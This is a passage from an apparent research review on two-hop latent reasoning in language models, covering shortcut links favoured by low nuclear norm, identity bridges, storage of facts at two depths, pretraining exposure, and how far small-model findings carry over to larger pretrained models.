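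The link arises because gradient descent prefers simple solutions. In this network, it tends towards the matrix of scores W that has the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, while every right output still beats every wrong one by a fixed margin. A simplified case shows what this does. Keep only the inputs *Misery* and King and the outputs King and United States, and suppose that training requires a score of 1 for *Misery* → King, King → United States and King → King. The score x for *Misery* → United States is free:

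W = [[1, x], [1, 1]]

With x = 0, the nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24. With x = 1, the two rows are identical and the norm falls to 2. The solution with the lower norm therefore copies King's link to the United States into the row for *Misery*.

Without the identity pair, the score for King → King is also free. The norm is then 2 whether both free scores are 0 or both are 1, so copying the row doesn't reduce it. The full problem has more terms. Lin and colleagues prove, for one relation per hop and many entities, that the right answer scores highest on every two-hop question with the identity pairs and is outscored without them. The proof also assumes that the best solution has a particular symmetric form.

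In this simplest case, the subject alone determines the answer, so a direct link between them works perfectly. With nine possible first relations, each subject has nine possible answers, and summing scores is not a good way to match one answer to "author" and another to "publisher". As expected, Emb-MLP gets worse as the number of relations grows. Standard GPT-2 does too, as do 12-layer models in the style of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma, which also start near 100%. Lin and colleagues conclude that these transformers mostly learn the same shortcut.

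Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights made GPT-2 more accurate with many relations. As accuracy rose, the hidden states for "*Misery*, author" moved closer to those for "King". The model may really be solving the task in two steps, but the evidence shows only that these hidden states are similar, not whether the model uses them.

Lin and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in pretrained models, which they fine-tuned on single facts. They left the first relation out of the prompt, as in "the novel was born in the city of". Fine-tuning made the right city more probable after this incomplete prompt for questions that the models then answered correctly, but only slightly more probable for questions that they still got wrong. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a direct link between the subject and the answer. However, a model could easily fill in the missing relation, since a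 novel's birthplace can only sensibly mean its author's, and then go through the author as usual. Biran and colleagues use a similar incomplete prompt to filter out shortcuts, so their filter may also remove some questions that the model answers in two steps.

### Copies, form and exposure

The small models allow a fairly clear choice between two of the explanations. Suppose King is the bridge entity, his nationality is a practised fact and his birthplace an isolated one. In the standard 8-layer model, *Misery* produces the same layer 5 state for King in the nationality and birthplace questions, because the second relation comes later in the prompt and cannot affect it. The upper layers can retrieve his nationality from this state but not his birthplace. The form of the bridge entity therefore can't explain why one question succeeds and the other fails, but the lack of a second copy of the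 birthplace fact can.

A copy of the fact in the upper layers helps only if King is represented in a form those layers can use, which is why accuracy with isolated first facts rises so late in training. If the upper layers have no copy, as in back-patching or a model with shared weights, the early layers can help only if the representation of King inferred from the first hop resembles the one formed when the prompt names him. This condition failed in Qwen2.5-7B, where Shi found a mismatch between the two after fine-tuning.

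The results with the identity bridge don't contradict the argument for two copies, because a direct link avoids the second lookup. But they make correct answers to new two-hop questions weaker evidence of a second copy, because a model can answer correctly without one.

Exposure in pretraining could explain why real models succeed on some questions and not on others. Their training text doesn't divide facts cleanly into practised and isolated ones. Sentences such as "the American author of *Misery*" use King's nationality without naming him, and may encourage the model to store that fact at a second depth. But they also place *Misery* next to "American", the kind of exposure that Yang and colleagues regard as a source of shortcuts. Both effects predict that the model will do better on facts that often occur in combination. A test to distinguish them would need a question whose subject never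 occurs with the answer, but whose second fact often serves as the second hop for other subjects. A second copy of that fact would help the model answer, but it would have had no pairing of subject and answer to memorize.

The experiments in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* come close to testing this. Models could combine an invented fact with a natural one but not with another invented one. If facts must be stored at two depths, we would expect this result when the natural fact supplies the second hop, because pretraining could have placed it in the deeper layers, but we would expect the models to fail when it supplies the first.

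### From invented facts to pretrained models

Two features of the small models limit what we can infer from them about larger ones. The first is repetition. If each of the 3.5 million training steps used the full batch of 4,096 examples, the model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* went through its training data about 46,000 times. A pretrained model sees most facts far less often, so it may never complete the slow change from memorizing questions to solving them in two steps.

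The second is the density of combined facts. According to the same paper, small models generalize to new questions only if training includes at least about 5.4 two-hop questions for each individual fact. Abramov and colleagues (2025) found a ratio of only about 0.5 in the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, a Wikipedia-based question set. When they added connections to raise it to 6.25, their model learned to combine practised facts but still failed with isolated ones. The researchers who tested shared weights on Wikidata had to select the neighbourhoods of 100 especially well-connected people to get enough combinations. Their results show that the method works on real names and relations, but not that it works on facts as sparse as those in ordinary text.

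On both counts, we would expect pretrained models to do worse than they do. Without written reasoning, current models correctly answer roughly half of two-hop questions about facts they know. They may rely partly on direct links, and they have many more layers in which to store a fact. In LLaMA 3 70B, the bridge entity became readable, on average, about a third of the way through the network, which left the remaining layers for the second hop. The exact position of the transition in an 8-layer model is therefore a poor guide to its position in a larger one.

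The asymmetry between the hops seems to carry over better to larger models. In the small models, a new fact works as a first hop long before it works as a second, if it ever does. In GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B, edits to early layers work far better for the first fact than for the second. The small-model experiments don't show whether the second fact sits in attention or feed-forward weights, because none of them removed the two kinds of module separately in the upper layers. A simple test in an eight-layer network would be to set the feed-forward outputs of layers 6–8 to their average values, let attention deliver the bridge entity as usual, and check whether the model can still name the answer.
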